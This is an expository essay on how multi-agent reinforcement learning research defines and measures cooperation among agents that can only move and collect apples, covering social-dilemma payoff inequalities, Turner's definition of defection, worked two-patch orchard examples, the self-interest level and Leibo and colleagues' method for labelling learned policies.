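# Defining cooperation for learning agents that can only move and collect resources

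## What can cooperation mean for agents that only move and collect?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which researchers train several programs, called agents, in a shared world. Much of this work concerns social dilemmas, where each agent gains by making a choice that leaves the group worse off if all of them make it. A common test world is a small grid where agents collect apples. In its simplest version, agents can only move and collect. They cannot send messages, hand over apples, punish rivals or enter agreements. No action in such a world means "cooperate", so researchers have to compute whether the agents' learned behaviour is cooperative from where they went and what they took. Researchers have developed several ways of doing this, which give conflicting results.

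### Learning on a grid of apples

In a simple case, a single agent moves around a grid that contains apples. At each step it observes its surroundings, usually the tiles within a certain distance, and then moves one tile or stays where it is. Stepping onto an apple collects it and gives the agent a reward of 1. The agent starts by moving more or less at random, and the learning algorithm gradually shifts it towards moves that have led to reward. Nobody programs it to seek apples or shows it how to reach them. Through this process the agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes.

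Later rewards usually count for less. If the agent receives reward $r_t$ at step $t$, training looks for the policy with the largest expected value of

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, set $\gamma$ to 0.99 by default, which makes an apple a hundred steps away worth about 0.37 of an apple now. So an agent that leaves fruit for later gives something up even when nobody else is around to take it.

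With a second agent on the grid, the world becomes a Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define a Markov game by a set of states (here, where the agents stand and which apples remain), a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted, and a reward function for each agent. They sort these games by how the agents' rewards relate. In some, all agents receive the same reward. In others, the rewards sum to zero, so one agent's gain is another's loss. The rest are mixed-motive. Apple gathering is normally mixed-motive because the agents compete for each apple, but how they all behave can affect how many apples will be available.

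The agents in most of these experiments are independent, self-interested learners. Each one adjusts its policy from its own observations and reward, and treats the others as part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a form of bounded rationality, because the agents don't reason about one another's learning. Each agent's environment also keeps changing, since every improvement in one policy changes what the others experience. If an agent learns to go right because it finds fewer and fewer apples on the left side of the grid, it would learn the same thing whether a rival had taken the apples or they had stopped growing. "Self-interested" describes which reward the algorithm maximises, and the term alone is not a good reason to infer more about the agent.

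### The dilemma with labelled moves

Game theorists have long studied the conflict between individual and group in a much smaller model, the Prisoner's Dilemma. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017) gives a version in which the police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies against the other, the one who testifies goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying takes a year off a suspect's own sentence whatever the other does, but if both suspects testify for this reason, each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent.

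Here, staying silent is cooperation and testifying is defection. A player can receive one of four payoffs: $R$, the reward when both cooperate; $P$, the punishment when both defect; $T$, the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator; and $S$, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) uses $T=3$, $R=2$, $P=1$ and $S=0$. In the formulation that Leibo and colleagues adopt, a game is a social dilemma if it satisfies the first three inequalities below and at least one of the last two.

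| Inequality | Meaning | With Wu's values |
|---|---|---|
| $R > P$ | Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection | 2 > 1 |
| $R > S$ | Mutual cooperation beats being exploited | 2 > 0 |
| $2R > T + S$ | Steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other | 4 > 3 |
| $T > R$ (greed) | Exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it | 3 > 2 |
| $P > S$ (fear) | Mutual defection beats being exploited | 1 > 0 |

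Greed and fear are technical terms for the differences $T-R$ and $P-S$. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* explicitly sets aside the emotional meanings, and this is the only sensible reading for learning agents. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both greed and fear. Stag Hunt, with $R=4$, $T=3$, $P=1$ and $S=0$, involves only fear, since an agent has a reason to defect only if it expects its partner to defect. In Chicken, with $T=4$, $R=3$, $S=1$ and $P=0$, the only reason to defect is greed.

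We can't write down any of these inequalities until we decide which move is C and which is D. This is easy in two-by-two games because, according to *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, each strategy is named after how human players would describe their own behaviour, and the name stays with the move. Cooperation can then be measured by counting C moves. Wu trained fifteen agents on a group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma and counted the rounds in which each one played C. They did so in about 95% of rounds when their reputations affected their rewards, and in hardly any when they did not. In the apple-gathering half of the same study, Wu had no C moves to count and instead used five other measures, none of them called cooperation, including the average number of apples per agent and the average time at which agents collected them.

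### What remains when agents can only move

A step north is neither cooperative nor selfish. Even a step onto an apple can be harmless if the patch is full but ruinous if that apple is the last one. Leibo and colleagues concluded that cooperativeness is a property of policies, not elementary actions. They based the concept of a sequential social dilemma on this idea, treating cooperation and defection as whole policies carried out over many steps.

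Many test worlds make the problem easier by giving agents actions besides moving and collecting. Wu's agents pass on opinions of one another. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026), agents can raise or lower each other's rewards. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier work in which agents make gifts or sign contracts with payments that depend on what everyone does. Several gathering worlds also include a tagging beam that removes another agent from play for a while. Each of these actions has a fairly plain social meaning, so a researcher who counts beam shots, for example, has at least a first guess at which agents are aggressive. Without such actions, agents can still affect one another, but only through where they move and what they collect.

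The most studied of these effects is using up a resource. A common-pool resource is a stock that anyone can draw on and that each withdrawal reduces for the others. In the orchard that Willis and colleagues used, an apple regrows with a probability proportional to the number of apples left in its patch, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Whoever picks an apple keeps all of it, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth. Suppose that picking one apple now leaves the group with 4.5 fewer apples later, a loss spread evenly over $n$ agents. The picker gains 1 and loses $4.5/n$. With four agents it loses about 1.1, so even a selfish agent does better not to pick. With five it loses 0.9, so a selfish agent gains by picking, though the group as a whole ends up 3.5 apples worse off. I chose 4.5 so that the incentive changes between four and five agents, as the behaviour did in the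 experiment. All five of Willis and colleagues' training runs kept the orchard productive with two to four agents, but with five to seven the agents quickly ate everything and then had nothing.

Reaching an apple first matters even where apples always grow back. Leibo and colleagues note that two peaceful gatherers can still head for the same apple, and the one that arrives second gets nothing for the trip. If two agents cannot share a tile, an agent can also block others by waiting in a narrow corridor, or let them through by stepping aside. In Wu's orchard, apples cannot regrow on an occupied tile, so an agent that idles on a bare patch stops apples from growing there without collecting any.

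Finally, an agent can leave something behind, usually apples, which seed more apples. Willis and colleagues also used a mushroom world in which eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. A red mushroom rewards only the agent that eats it, while a blue one rewards every agent except the eater. Agents still only walk and eat, but eating a blue mushroom is very close to an action labelled "cooperate", because the designers built its social meaning into the reward. In an orchard where every apple gives a reward of 1 to whoever picks it, the reward doesn't mark any action as cooperative.

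Other meanings of "cooperation" in this literature are easier to observe. *Coordination Matters* (2026) includes a grid where some food items can only be collected by several agents together, and each joint pickup happens at a specific time and place. In the orchard, the behaviour most people would want to call cooperative is leaving an apple unpicked, which is harder to observe because there is no comparable event to record.

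### Restraint leaves no event in the record

Restraint means leaving a resource that one could have collected. The trajectory, the record of one episode, lists positions, actions, pickups and rewards at each step, so it records the apples an agent took but not the ones it left. Listing every apple left would not be informative, because an agent that picks one apple out of thirty leaves twenty-nine, most of them out of reach. Researchers therefore have to decide which uncollected apples count as restraint.

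Wu's rule for counting restraint is an example of such a decision, and every part of the rule is a choice. An observing agent records −1 if it sees another agent eat one of the last two apples in the observer's view, and +1 if it sees another agent stand next to such an apple without eating it. The same apple may be one of the last two in one observer's view and one of ten in another's. An agent that stays away from a depleted patch earns no credit under this clause, while one that lingers beside the last apple can earn it repeatedly. Wu also adds each agent's reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward at every step, so a perfect reputation adds as much reward per step as eating an apple. The agents are therefore trained on the definition itself, and a high score partly reflects that training.

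The state of the orchard is not enough to show whether the agents cooperated. Wu points out that in earlier work on the same kind of world, agents that had not held back from collecting still ended up with a lasting supply of apples, because they had learned to tag their rivals out of play.

### What an operational criterion must supply

An operational criterion is a rule that labels a policy cooperative or defecting using quantities that researchers can compute from trajectories or simulations. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a framework from the social sciences that is useful for analyzing such rules, though they wrote about evaluating generative AI. They separate the loose background concept, the explicit definition that narrows it, the instrument used to measure it, and the resulting measurements. A dispute over whether a number is right may be a dispute over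 the definition, in which case more careful counting will not resolve it.

For agents that only move and collect, one trial rule is that an agent cooperates if it takes no more than half the apples. This rule is based on a measured quantity, the agent's share of all pickups. Other rules are based on how much the areas where two agents collect overlap, or how much worse off one agent is because of another.

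The rule also sets a threshold of one half. Behaviour usually comes in degrees, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge. They pick two thresholds on a scale such as aggressiveness, call policies below the lower one cooperative and those above the upper one defecting, and leave the policies in between unlabelled.

A criterion for cooperation needs a reference group or a baseline, meaning behaviour with which to compare what the agents actually do. An agent that takes 60% of the apples looks greedy if its partner is equally capable, but less so if its partner has never learned to find the far side of the grid. Willis and colleagues use agents trained on the group's total reward as the baseline. If self-interested agents collect about as much in total as those agents do, they count as fully cooperating. This avoids having to define a fair share, but it doesn't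 show which agent cooperated, and the result depends on how well the comparison agents have learned.

The hardest part is giving a reason to think that the quantity tracks cooperation at all. Wallach and colleagues observe that abstract concepts have no directly observable, agreed labels to check a measurement against. Researchers can instead collect different kinds of evidence, starting with whether the measure looks reasonable on its face. The half-the-apples rule looks reasonable at first, but two agents that strip the orchard bare in a minute and split the apples evenly would both pass it.

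Researchers often skip this step, and not only in apple worlds. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of AI benchmarks that found more than half used a contested definition or none, and slightly less than half reported no validation. Papers still claim that a training method produces cooperation, as *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) does in its title. Such a claim can be no better than the criterion used to judge cooperation. If agents score higher by keeping apart, a method that merely makes them avoid each other will also appear to produce cooperation.

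How much can hang on the label is clearest in a case where every move already has one. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, simulated pairs of learning agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings. They had derived a formula to predict which combinations would lead to cooperation, and they scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect and a predictor that always gives the same answer gets at most 0.5. To score it they first had to say which outcomes were cooperative, and they tried three definitions on the moves that the agents played:

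- Both agents defect together less than half the time. The formula scored about 0.95.
- Both agents cooperate together at least half the time. It scored between 0.6 and 0.7.
- Both cooperate together more than half as often as they would under win-stay, lose-shift, a forgiving strategy that returns to cooperation after a lapse. It scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

The gap comes largely from rounds in which one agent cooperates and the other defects. Imagine a pair that cooperates together in 40% of rounds, defects together in 25%, and has one agent cooperating while the other defects in the remaining 35%. This pair is cooperative under the first definition but not the second. If win-stay, lose-shift would have produced mutual cooperation 70% of the time, the third definition sets the threshold for mutual cooperation at 35%, so the pair is cooperative under that one too. Meylahn and Schäfer read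 their result modestly, as showing that the formula gives the point at which mutual defection stops dominating but is a poorer guide to full mutual cooperation.

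## When does a gathering world contain anything to cooperate about?

Calling an agent cooperative means little unless it could have gained by reducing the group's total harvest. In some gathering worlds, the same number of apples appears whatever the agents do, so an agent that takes more leaves less for the others, but the group collects just as much. Taking more can reduce the group's total when apples regrow only while other apples remain. Whether "defection" means anything therefore depends largely on how apples reappear, and a definition stated in payoffs makes this precise.

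### A gain at the group's expense

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, proposed such a definition for games in which each player chooses a strategy once. A strategy profile $s$ lists one strategy for every player, and $s_{-i}$ lists everyone's except player $i$'s. Player $j$ receives the payoff $P_j$ and has a weight $\alpha_j$, zero or more, for how much that payoff counts. Player $i$'s action $a$ is a defection against the profile and the weights if it satisfies two conditions:

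$$P_i(a, s_{-i}) > P_i(s_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{(personal gain)}$$

$$\sum_j \alpha_j P_j(a, s_{-i}) < \sum_j \alpha_j P_j(s_i, s_{-i}) \quad \text{(social loss)}$$

A gathering world can be treated as a game in which each player's action is a whole policy and the payoff is the expected number of apples. By Turner's definition, players cooperate when they keep to a profile even though someone had the opportunity to defect from it, so cooperation is possible only where someone can defect.

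Four results follow almost immediately.

- **Constant-sum games.** If the payoffs always add up to the same number and the weights are equal, no action can lower the sum, so there is no defection.
- **Common-payoff games.** If all players receive the same payoff, whatever raises the actor's payoff raises everyone's, and the weighted sum can't fall.
- **Nash equilibria.** In a Nash equilibrium every player's strategy is already a best response, the one that earns that player the most given what the others do. No action brings a personal gain, so the first condition fails.
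- **Pareto improvements.** If an action leaves no player worse off, the weighted sum can't fall, and the second condition fails.

The AI researcher Joel Leibo told Turner that the first two results make formal sense of the proverb "all's fair in love and war."

Whether a move is a defection depends on the profile it departs from. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a three-player game in which the group total is highest when exactly one player chooses D. If all three choose C, each gets 2. The first player to switch to D gets 4 and the total rises from 6 to 7, so the switch isn't a defection by Turner's definition. The second to switch goes from 1.5 to 2.5 while the total falls to 5, which is a defection. The third gains nothing by switching, though the total drops to 0. A study that applies the definition to apple gatherers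 therefore has to choose a reference profile first. Turner suggested picking a desired profile in which agents don't shoot each other and classifying departures from it, but acknowledged that this choice remains a free parameter.

The second condition adds up different players' weighted payoffs, which makes sense only if the payoffs are in a common unit. Readers of Turner's proposal objected to this assumption. One imagined taking milk from a neighbour who is out and leaving potatoes in exchange. A nearby market would provide a going rate, but on a desert island nothing determines how few potatoes would make the trade a theft. Anyone free to choose the weights could also excuse their own defection by declaring that their payoff matters more. Turner replied that the definition identifies defection under a given weighting and isn't meant to settle how to compare payoffs or which weighting is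 fair. Turner did agree that comparability is a strong assumption.

The assumption is easier to accept for apple gatherers, since every agent usually gets a reward of 1 per apple, but that number is still the programmer's choice. If the programmer gave one agent a reward of 10 per apple, its best policy would stay the same, but its losses would count ten times as much in the group total. Turner noted that the agents' reward functions should probably be identical for this kind of analysis.

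### The two-patch orchard

In a small example, two agents, A and B, gather apples for ten rounds from two patches that start with 4 apples each. In every round, each agent may take up to 2 apples from each patch. A patch refills to 4 if at least 2 apples remain after the round; otherwise, nothing grows there again. This simplifies the regrowth rule of published orchard worlds such as HarvestPatch in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), where an emptied patch also stays empty.

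Suppose A and B each keep to one patch and take 2 apples a round. Both patches refill every round, and after 10 rounds each agent has 20 apples. Now suppose A also takes 2 apples from B's patch in round 1. Since B has taken 2 as well, the patch is empty and never refills. A finishes with 22 apples and B with 2. A has gained 2 apples while the group total has fallen by 16, from 40 to 24, so A has defected against the profile in which each agent keeps to one patch.

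This calculation holds B's policy fixed, so B spends nine rounds at a dead patch. A different B might respond by taking 2 apples a round from A's patch, which would kill that patch in round 2 and leave A with 6 apples and B with 4. Against this B, A's raid lowers A's payoff from 20 to 6, so the first condition rules it out as a defection.

Timing matters too. If A raids B's patch in round $t$ and B doesn't respond, A still gains 2 apples and B loses the $2(10-t)$ it would have picked in later rounds. The group total changes by

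$$2 - 2(10-t) = 2t - 18 .$$

Through round 8, a raid lowers the total and is a defection. In round 9, A's gain equals B's loss. In round 10, B loses nothing because no later harvest depends on the patch, and the total rises from 40 to 42. The raid is then a Pareto improvement, since A takes 2 apples that would otherwise have gone to waste. Counting visits to the other agent's patch would not distinguish this raid from one in round 1.

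If both agents take everything they can from the start, each gets 4 apples and the orchard is bare after one round. Neither can defect against this profile, because it is a Nash equilibrium. If B takes 2 apples from each patch every round, A cannot get more than 2 from either patch before that patch dies, no matter when A harvests. So agents can lack opportunities to defect in a ruined orchard as well as in a harmless one.

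*Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) recounts a result by Kalai and Kalai that helps separate the two kinds of case. Every two-player game splits in exactly one way into a shared part, where both players get the same payoff, and an opposed part, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The shared part is half the sum of the two payoffs, and the opposed part is half their difference. When A and B keep to their own patches, the shared part is 20 and the opposed part is 0. After a raid in round 1, the shared part is 12 and the opposed part is +10 for A and −10 for B. A gains 10 in competition with B and loses 8 along with B, for the net gain of 2. With two players and equal weights, every defection lowers the shared part and raises the actor's side of the opposed part by more.

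### The same orchard with a fixed supply

This version changes only how apples return. Each patch begins empty and receives 2 new apples at the start of every round, whatever the agents did before, so 40 apples appear over the ten rounds. If each agent takes 2 a round, each finishes with 20, as before. If A takes 3 of every 4 apples, A finishes with 30 and B with 10.

B has lost half its apples, but the total is still 40, so the second condition fails and nobody has defected by Turner's definition. Many people would still call A greedy, but that judgment is about how the agents divide the harvest, and it requires a standard of fairness that the payoffs alone don't supply. Unequal weights can supply one, but whether A has defected then depends entirely on the weights. If B's apples count double, the weighted sum falls from 60 to 50 and A has defected, whereas if A's count double, the sum rises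 from 60 to 70 and A has not.

Measures of cooperation can also lose their meaning when the supply rule changes. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test worlds, scores behaviour in Commons Harvest, an orchard that regrows, by the number of apples left on the map, because future harvests grow from those apples. In the fixed-supply orchard, the remaining apples have no effect on what grows, so a high count would only mean that the agents had left food uncollected.

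### Where a fixed supply still leaks

Few grid worlds are exactly constant-sum, even when the supply is fixed, because the agents may not collect everything. Suppose that in the fixed-supply orchard, apples rot at the end of the round in which they appear, and walking to the other patch takes as long as picking one apple. If A picks one apple at home each round, then walks over and takes both of B's, A gets 3 apples, B gets none, and one rots. Over ten rounds, A gains 10 apples compared with staying home, while the total collected falls from 40 to 30. A has defected without affecting how many apples grow. If apples lasted, either agent could collect the leftovers later, and the group would recover some of the loss.

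Collisions can lower the group's total without any defection. When two agents walk to the same apple while another rots elsewhere, the group loses an apple through poor coordination, and neither agent gains from the clash. Blocking can be defection if the blocker gains from it, as when an agent stands in a doorway to keep a room of apples for itself but can't eat them all in time. In an orchard like Wu's, where nothing grows on an occupied tile, even standing guard slightly reduces the supply.

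Discounting makes delay costly. In a fixed-supply world, the discounted total falls whenever apples wait to be picked, even if the agents eventually eat every one. In the regrowing orchard, discounting can reverse the verdict on a raid. Suppose an apple one round later is worth $\delta$ of an apple now. A's raid in round 1 brings 2 apples at once and costs B

$$2(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^9) .$$

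At $\delta = 0.9$ B loses about 11, and the raid is still clearly a defection. At $\delta = 0.5$ B loses 1.996, slightly less than A gains, and the raid is no longer a defection. With the default discount factor of 0.99 per step used by Leibo and colleagues, the raid stops being a defection once a round lasts 69 steps. A study that trains agents on discounted rewards but reports undiscounted totals may therefore label an act as defection even though it did not reduce the group's discounted reward.

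### Timers and regrowth in published worlds

Gathering, a world that Leibo and colleagues introduced, is close to the fixed-supply end. An apple reappears a set number of steps after an agent picks it, whether or not other apples remain nearby, so leaving it on the tile only delays its replacement. Restraint in such a world helps the group only if it lets another agent use its time better.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version with about 120 apple sites and a 25-step regrowth timer, which together produce at most 4.8 apples per step. Each agent can pick at most one apple per step, so four agents can't exceed that rate. The social dilemma comes from the tagging beam. Two hits remove a rival for 25 steps, but an agent isn't picking apples while it shoots, which lowers the group total. Without the beam, the agents would have little to cooperate about beyond keeping out of each other's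 way. Removing rivals is more useful when apples are scarcer, and when Leibo and colleagues lengthened the timer, the agents learned to fire more often.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of regrowth in one orchard. After an agent eats an apple, the tree bears again only while other apples hang nearby, and sooner if there are more of them. An apple that nobody eats eventually rots, and its tree bears again after a fixed delay regardless of its neighbours. Uneaten apples can therefore help keep the orchard alive, even if they look wasted.

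To check that this orchard is a social dilemma, the researchers drew a Schelling diagram, which shows how much an agent earns by cooperating or defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. The agents were five copies of a language model, GPT-6-Luna. Some were instructed to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score. Selfish agents earned more than group-minded ones, no matter how many of their partners were group-minded. The diagram shows a real conflict, but it is between two sets of instructions that the researchers had labelled in advance.

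They then tested eight language models in teams of five copies of the same model, without assigned roles. Every team stripped the orchard before the end of every trial. The Claude Opus 5.5 team made it last much longer than the others did by waiting for apples to regrow. When a single Opus agent played with four other models, this advantage disappeared, and the agent wrote in its notes that "Apples held back mostly go to others". If the other four will strip the patches anyway, eating quickly may be the best response. In that case the Opus agent wasn't defecting against them, although doing the same among restrained agents probably would have been defection.

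*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) tests for a social dilemma using the price of anarchy, which, unlike a Schelling diagram, doesn't require policies to be sorted into cooperators and defectors first. The price of anarchy is the highest group total that any joint policy can reach, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A game is a social dilemma if this ratio exceeds 1. In the regrowing two-patch orchard, the highest total is 44, because each patch can yield 2 apples a round for nine rounds and all 4 in the last. The worst equilibrium yields 8, since either agent can always secure 4 apples in round 1, so the price of anarchy is 5.5. In the fixed-supply version, with no travel penalty or rot, no agent gains by leaving apples behind, so every equilibrium yields 40 and the ratio is 1.

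### How much sharing would remove the conflict?

The price of anarchy gives the size of the loss. In their 2023 paper, Willis and colleagues wanted to know how hard the loss is to avoid, and measured this by how much reward the agents would have to share before cooperation paid. In their scheme, called reward exchange, each of $n$ agents keeps a proportion $s$ of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent $i$ then ends up with

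$$r_i' = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j .$$

At $s=1$ nobody shares anything. At $s=1/n$ every agent receives an equal part of the group total, so their interests coincide. The self-interest level $s^*$ is the largest proportion the agents can keep while cooperation still gives each of them the highest reward, whatever the others do. A high $s^*$ means a little sharing is enough to make cooperation each agent's best choice. Like Turner's definition, the calculation assumes a common currency that all agents value equally.

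As an example, suppose each agent in the two-patch orchard chooses between keeping to its own patch and also raiding the other patch in round 1. They get 20 each if both keep to their patches and 4 each if both raid. If only one raids, it gets 22 and the other gets 2. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against an agent that keeps to its patch, keeping to one's own yields 20 after the exchange, and raiding yields $22s + 2(1-s)$, or $2 + 20s$. Keeping is therefore better when $s$ is below 0.9. Against a raider, keeping yields $22 - 20s$ and raiding yields 4, so the threshold is again 0.9. If each agent hands over slightly more than a tenth of its harvest, neither gains by raiding.

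In the fixed-supply orchard, when A takes 3 of every 4 apples, A gains 10 and B loses 10. After the exchange, the change is worth $10s - 10(1-s)$ to A, which is positive when $s$ is above one half and zero at one half. Even complete sharing, at one half, only makes A indifferent, because A's restraint would not increase the group's total.

For the standard two-player games, Willis and colleagues found levels of 3/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 2/3 in both Chicken and Stag Hunt. The level usually falls as a group grows. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains $d$, and a cooperator provides a benefit $c$ spread evenly over the others. Its self-interest level is

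$$s^* = \frac{c}{c + d(n-1)} .$$

With $c=3$ and $d=1$, this is 3/4 for two players and 1/3 for seven.

These numbers depend on what counts as resolving a dilemma. *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas* (Roesch, Leonardos and Du, 2024) studies a related measure. The selfishness level is the smallest multiple of the group's total payoff that a designer must add to each player's payoff to make some group optimum a Nash equilibrium. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already a Nash equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be best whatever the other player does, which takes some sharing even in Stag Hunt. For two-player Markov games, Roesch and colleagues propose calculating the selfishness level in each state that presents a dilemma and taking the highest. A single state that allows gross exploitation then determines the score of the whole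 world. This was too complex to compute in their experiments with apple orchards, and they set the added multiple by hand.

In 2025 Willis and colleagues estimated the self-interest level of three grid worlds from Melting Pot, a widely used collection of multi-agent test worlds, by training agents in them. They first trained a single agent without any sharing and added others one at a time. Then they lowered $s$ in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step, and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. They took $s^*$ to be the largest value at which the group total was not statistically worse than the best they measured. Starting from selfish policies makes the test demanding. If training still moves the agents to a high group total, that is some evidence that they wouldn't get stuck in selfish behaviour from other starting points.

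| World | Agents | Self-interest level | Value of an agent's own reward relative to the same reward for one partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 2.5 to 3 times |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 2 to 2.5 times |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | None, since it was not a dilemma | – |

In Commons Harvest, where apples regrow, the average group total jumped from 295 apples when agents kept 33% of their rewards to 540 when they kept 29%. Sharing more than that did not raise the total further. The selfish policies typically took the last apple in a patch, while the policies trained with sharing were more restrained. A Schelling diagram showed that each additional restrained agent raised the group total, but that an agent always increased its own reward by switching to the selfish policy.

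The estimate still depends partly on how the agents were trained. Even the sharing agents collected less in total than one agent trained alone in the same orchard. With rewards fully pooled, all seven would have earned more if six had stood idle in an empty corner while the seventh used the policy learned alone. The total treated as full cooperation was therefore well below the best possible. The estimate also depends on the starting policies. When Willis and colleagues started with policies that had no experience of other agents, training reached the cooperative outcome with slightly less sharing than estimated, though more slowly.

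Clean Up gives agents a job besides gathering, because apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river. The agents had to share a little more here than in Commons Harvest. After training with reward exchange, one agent in a recorded run cleaned full-time and picked no apples. Its reward came from its share of the others' harvest, so a count of its own apples would miss its whole contribution.

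In Externality Mushrooms, Willis and colleagues found that agents were generally better off over a whole episode with the policies that ate more green mushrooms, even if they cared only about their own reward. The reward table alone makes the game look like a dilemma. A red mushroom gives its eater 1, while a green one gives 2 divided among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. But the green mushrooms that an agent eats seed more green ones, and it shares the reward when the others eat those. Agents trained from scratch in the full group ate almost only red mushrooms and did worse for themselves as well as for the group, so their behaviour was a failure of learning. The group total was highest when one of the five agents used the policy that the researchers had labelled defecting. By Turner's definition, an agent that switches to that policy while the other four keep eating green mushrooms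 has not defected, because the switch raises the total.

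## How have learned policies been sorted into cooperators and defectors?

Researchers usually show that a world contains a social dilemma by comparing two sets of learned policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting. Leibo and colleagues introduced the usual method in 2017. They score how each policy behaves, label the policies at the two ends of the scale, and have these play one another to see whether the payoffs form a dilemma.

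### From a behaviour score to a payoff matrix

Write $\alpha(\pi)$ for the score of policy $\pi$, such as how often it fires a tagging beam. A lower threshold $\alpha_c$ and an upper threshold $\alpha_d$ define a cooperative set $\Pi^C$ and a defecting set $\Pi^D$:

$$\alpha(\pi) < \alpha_c \iff \pi \in \Pi^C, \qquad \alpha(\pi) > \alpha_d \iff \pi \in \Pi^D .$$

Now let $V(\pi, \pi')$ be the discounted reward that an agent can expect when it follows $\pi$ and its partner follows $\pi'$. Taking $\pi^C$ from the cooperative set and $\pi^D$ from the defecting set gives the four payoffs of a two-by-two game:

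$$R = V(\pi^C, \pi^C), \quad S = V(\pi^C, \pi^D), \quad T = V(\pi^D, \pi^C), \quad P = V(\pi^D, \pi^D).$$

A sequential social dilemma is a Markov game together with a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies, where the four payoffs satisfy the dilemma inequalities from at least one starting state. Because the definition includes the policy sets, the Markov game alone does not determine whether there is a dilemma.

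Nobody can calculate these payoffs by hand for a grid world, so Leibo and colleagues estimate them by simulation:

1. Train many agents and sort their policies into the two sets.
2. Draw one cooperative and one defecting policy for each of the two players.
3. Play the policies against each other for an episode and enter the rewards in the matching cells of the matrix.
4. Repeat with new draws until the average in each cell settles.
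5. Check the averages against the inequalities.

The result is an empirical payoff matrix, in which a whole episode is represented as if each agent had made a single choice between two policies at the start. In the two-patch orchard, the score could be the number of apples an agent takes from the other's patch in round 1. A policy that takes none would count as cooperative, and one that takes 2 as defecting. The matrix is then $R=20$, $S=2$, $T=22$ and $P=4$, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma from the last section.

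### Aggression in Gathering

Leibo and colleagues first applied the method to two players in Gathering, where apples return on a timer and two hits from the tagging beam temporarily remove a player. A hit gives neither player a reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. They calculated the score by dividing the number of shots by the time that both players were in play.

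Agents trained for 40 million steps in each of several settings, which differed in how long apples took to return and how long a hit removed a player. Scarcer apples and longer removals both made agents fire more. These differences appeared early in training, and where further training changed the firing rate, the rate nearly always rose. When apples were very plentiful, an agent had nothing to gain by removing the other, because one agent alone couldn't eat the apples as fast as they returned.

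For the payoff matrices, the cooperative policies came from worlds with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and the defecting policies came from worlds with scarce apples and long time-outs. Not every setting produced a dilemma, but most of those that did produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed arises because an aggressive agent can remove a peaceful partner and eat alone. Fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent with an aggressive partner gets none.

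In their other world, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. A wolf's defection score was how often it caught the prey alone. Here the payoff matrices included Chicken and Stag Hunt as well as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some pairs cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

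Larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. A Prisoner's Dilemma matrix can describe either world, but it doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn.

This result also makes the labels harder to interpret, because if a small network fires rarely only because it can't learn to aim, its low score still classes it as a cooperator. Leibo and colleagues don't claim that the score measures anything like goodwill, but a reader who sees only the label could easily think it does.

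### Scoring agents that have no beam

Without a beam, every policy has an aggression score of zero and counts as cooperative, even when two agents strip an orchard bare. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), agents with tagging disabled frequently used up the apples in a regrowing orchard before the episode ended. A replacement score has to be based on where agents go and what they pick up.

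In *Escaping the State of Nature*, an undergraduate thesis, Long (2019) sorted policies by how often they invaded other agents' territory. Agents on a small grid claim squares by stepping on them, and stepping onto another agent's square is an invasion. Long called policies with fewer than 5 invasions per hundred moves cooperative and those with more than 15 defecting. Under the game's rules, the invader gained 10 points and the owner lost 25, so Long did not have to interpret what an invasion meant. In an orchard without such rules, the researcher would first have to decide which agent owns each patch.

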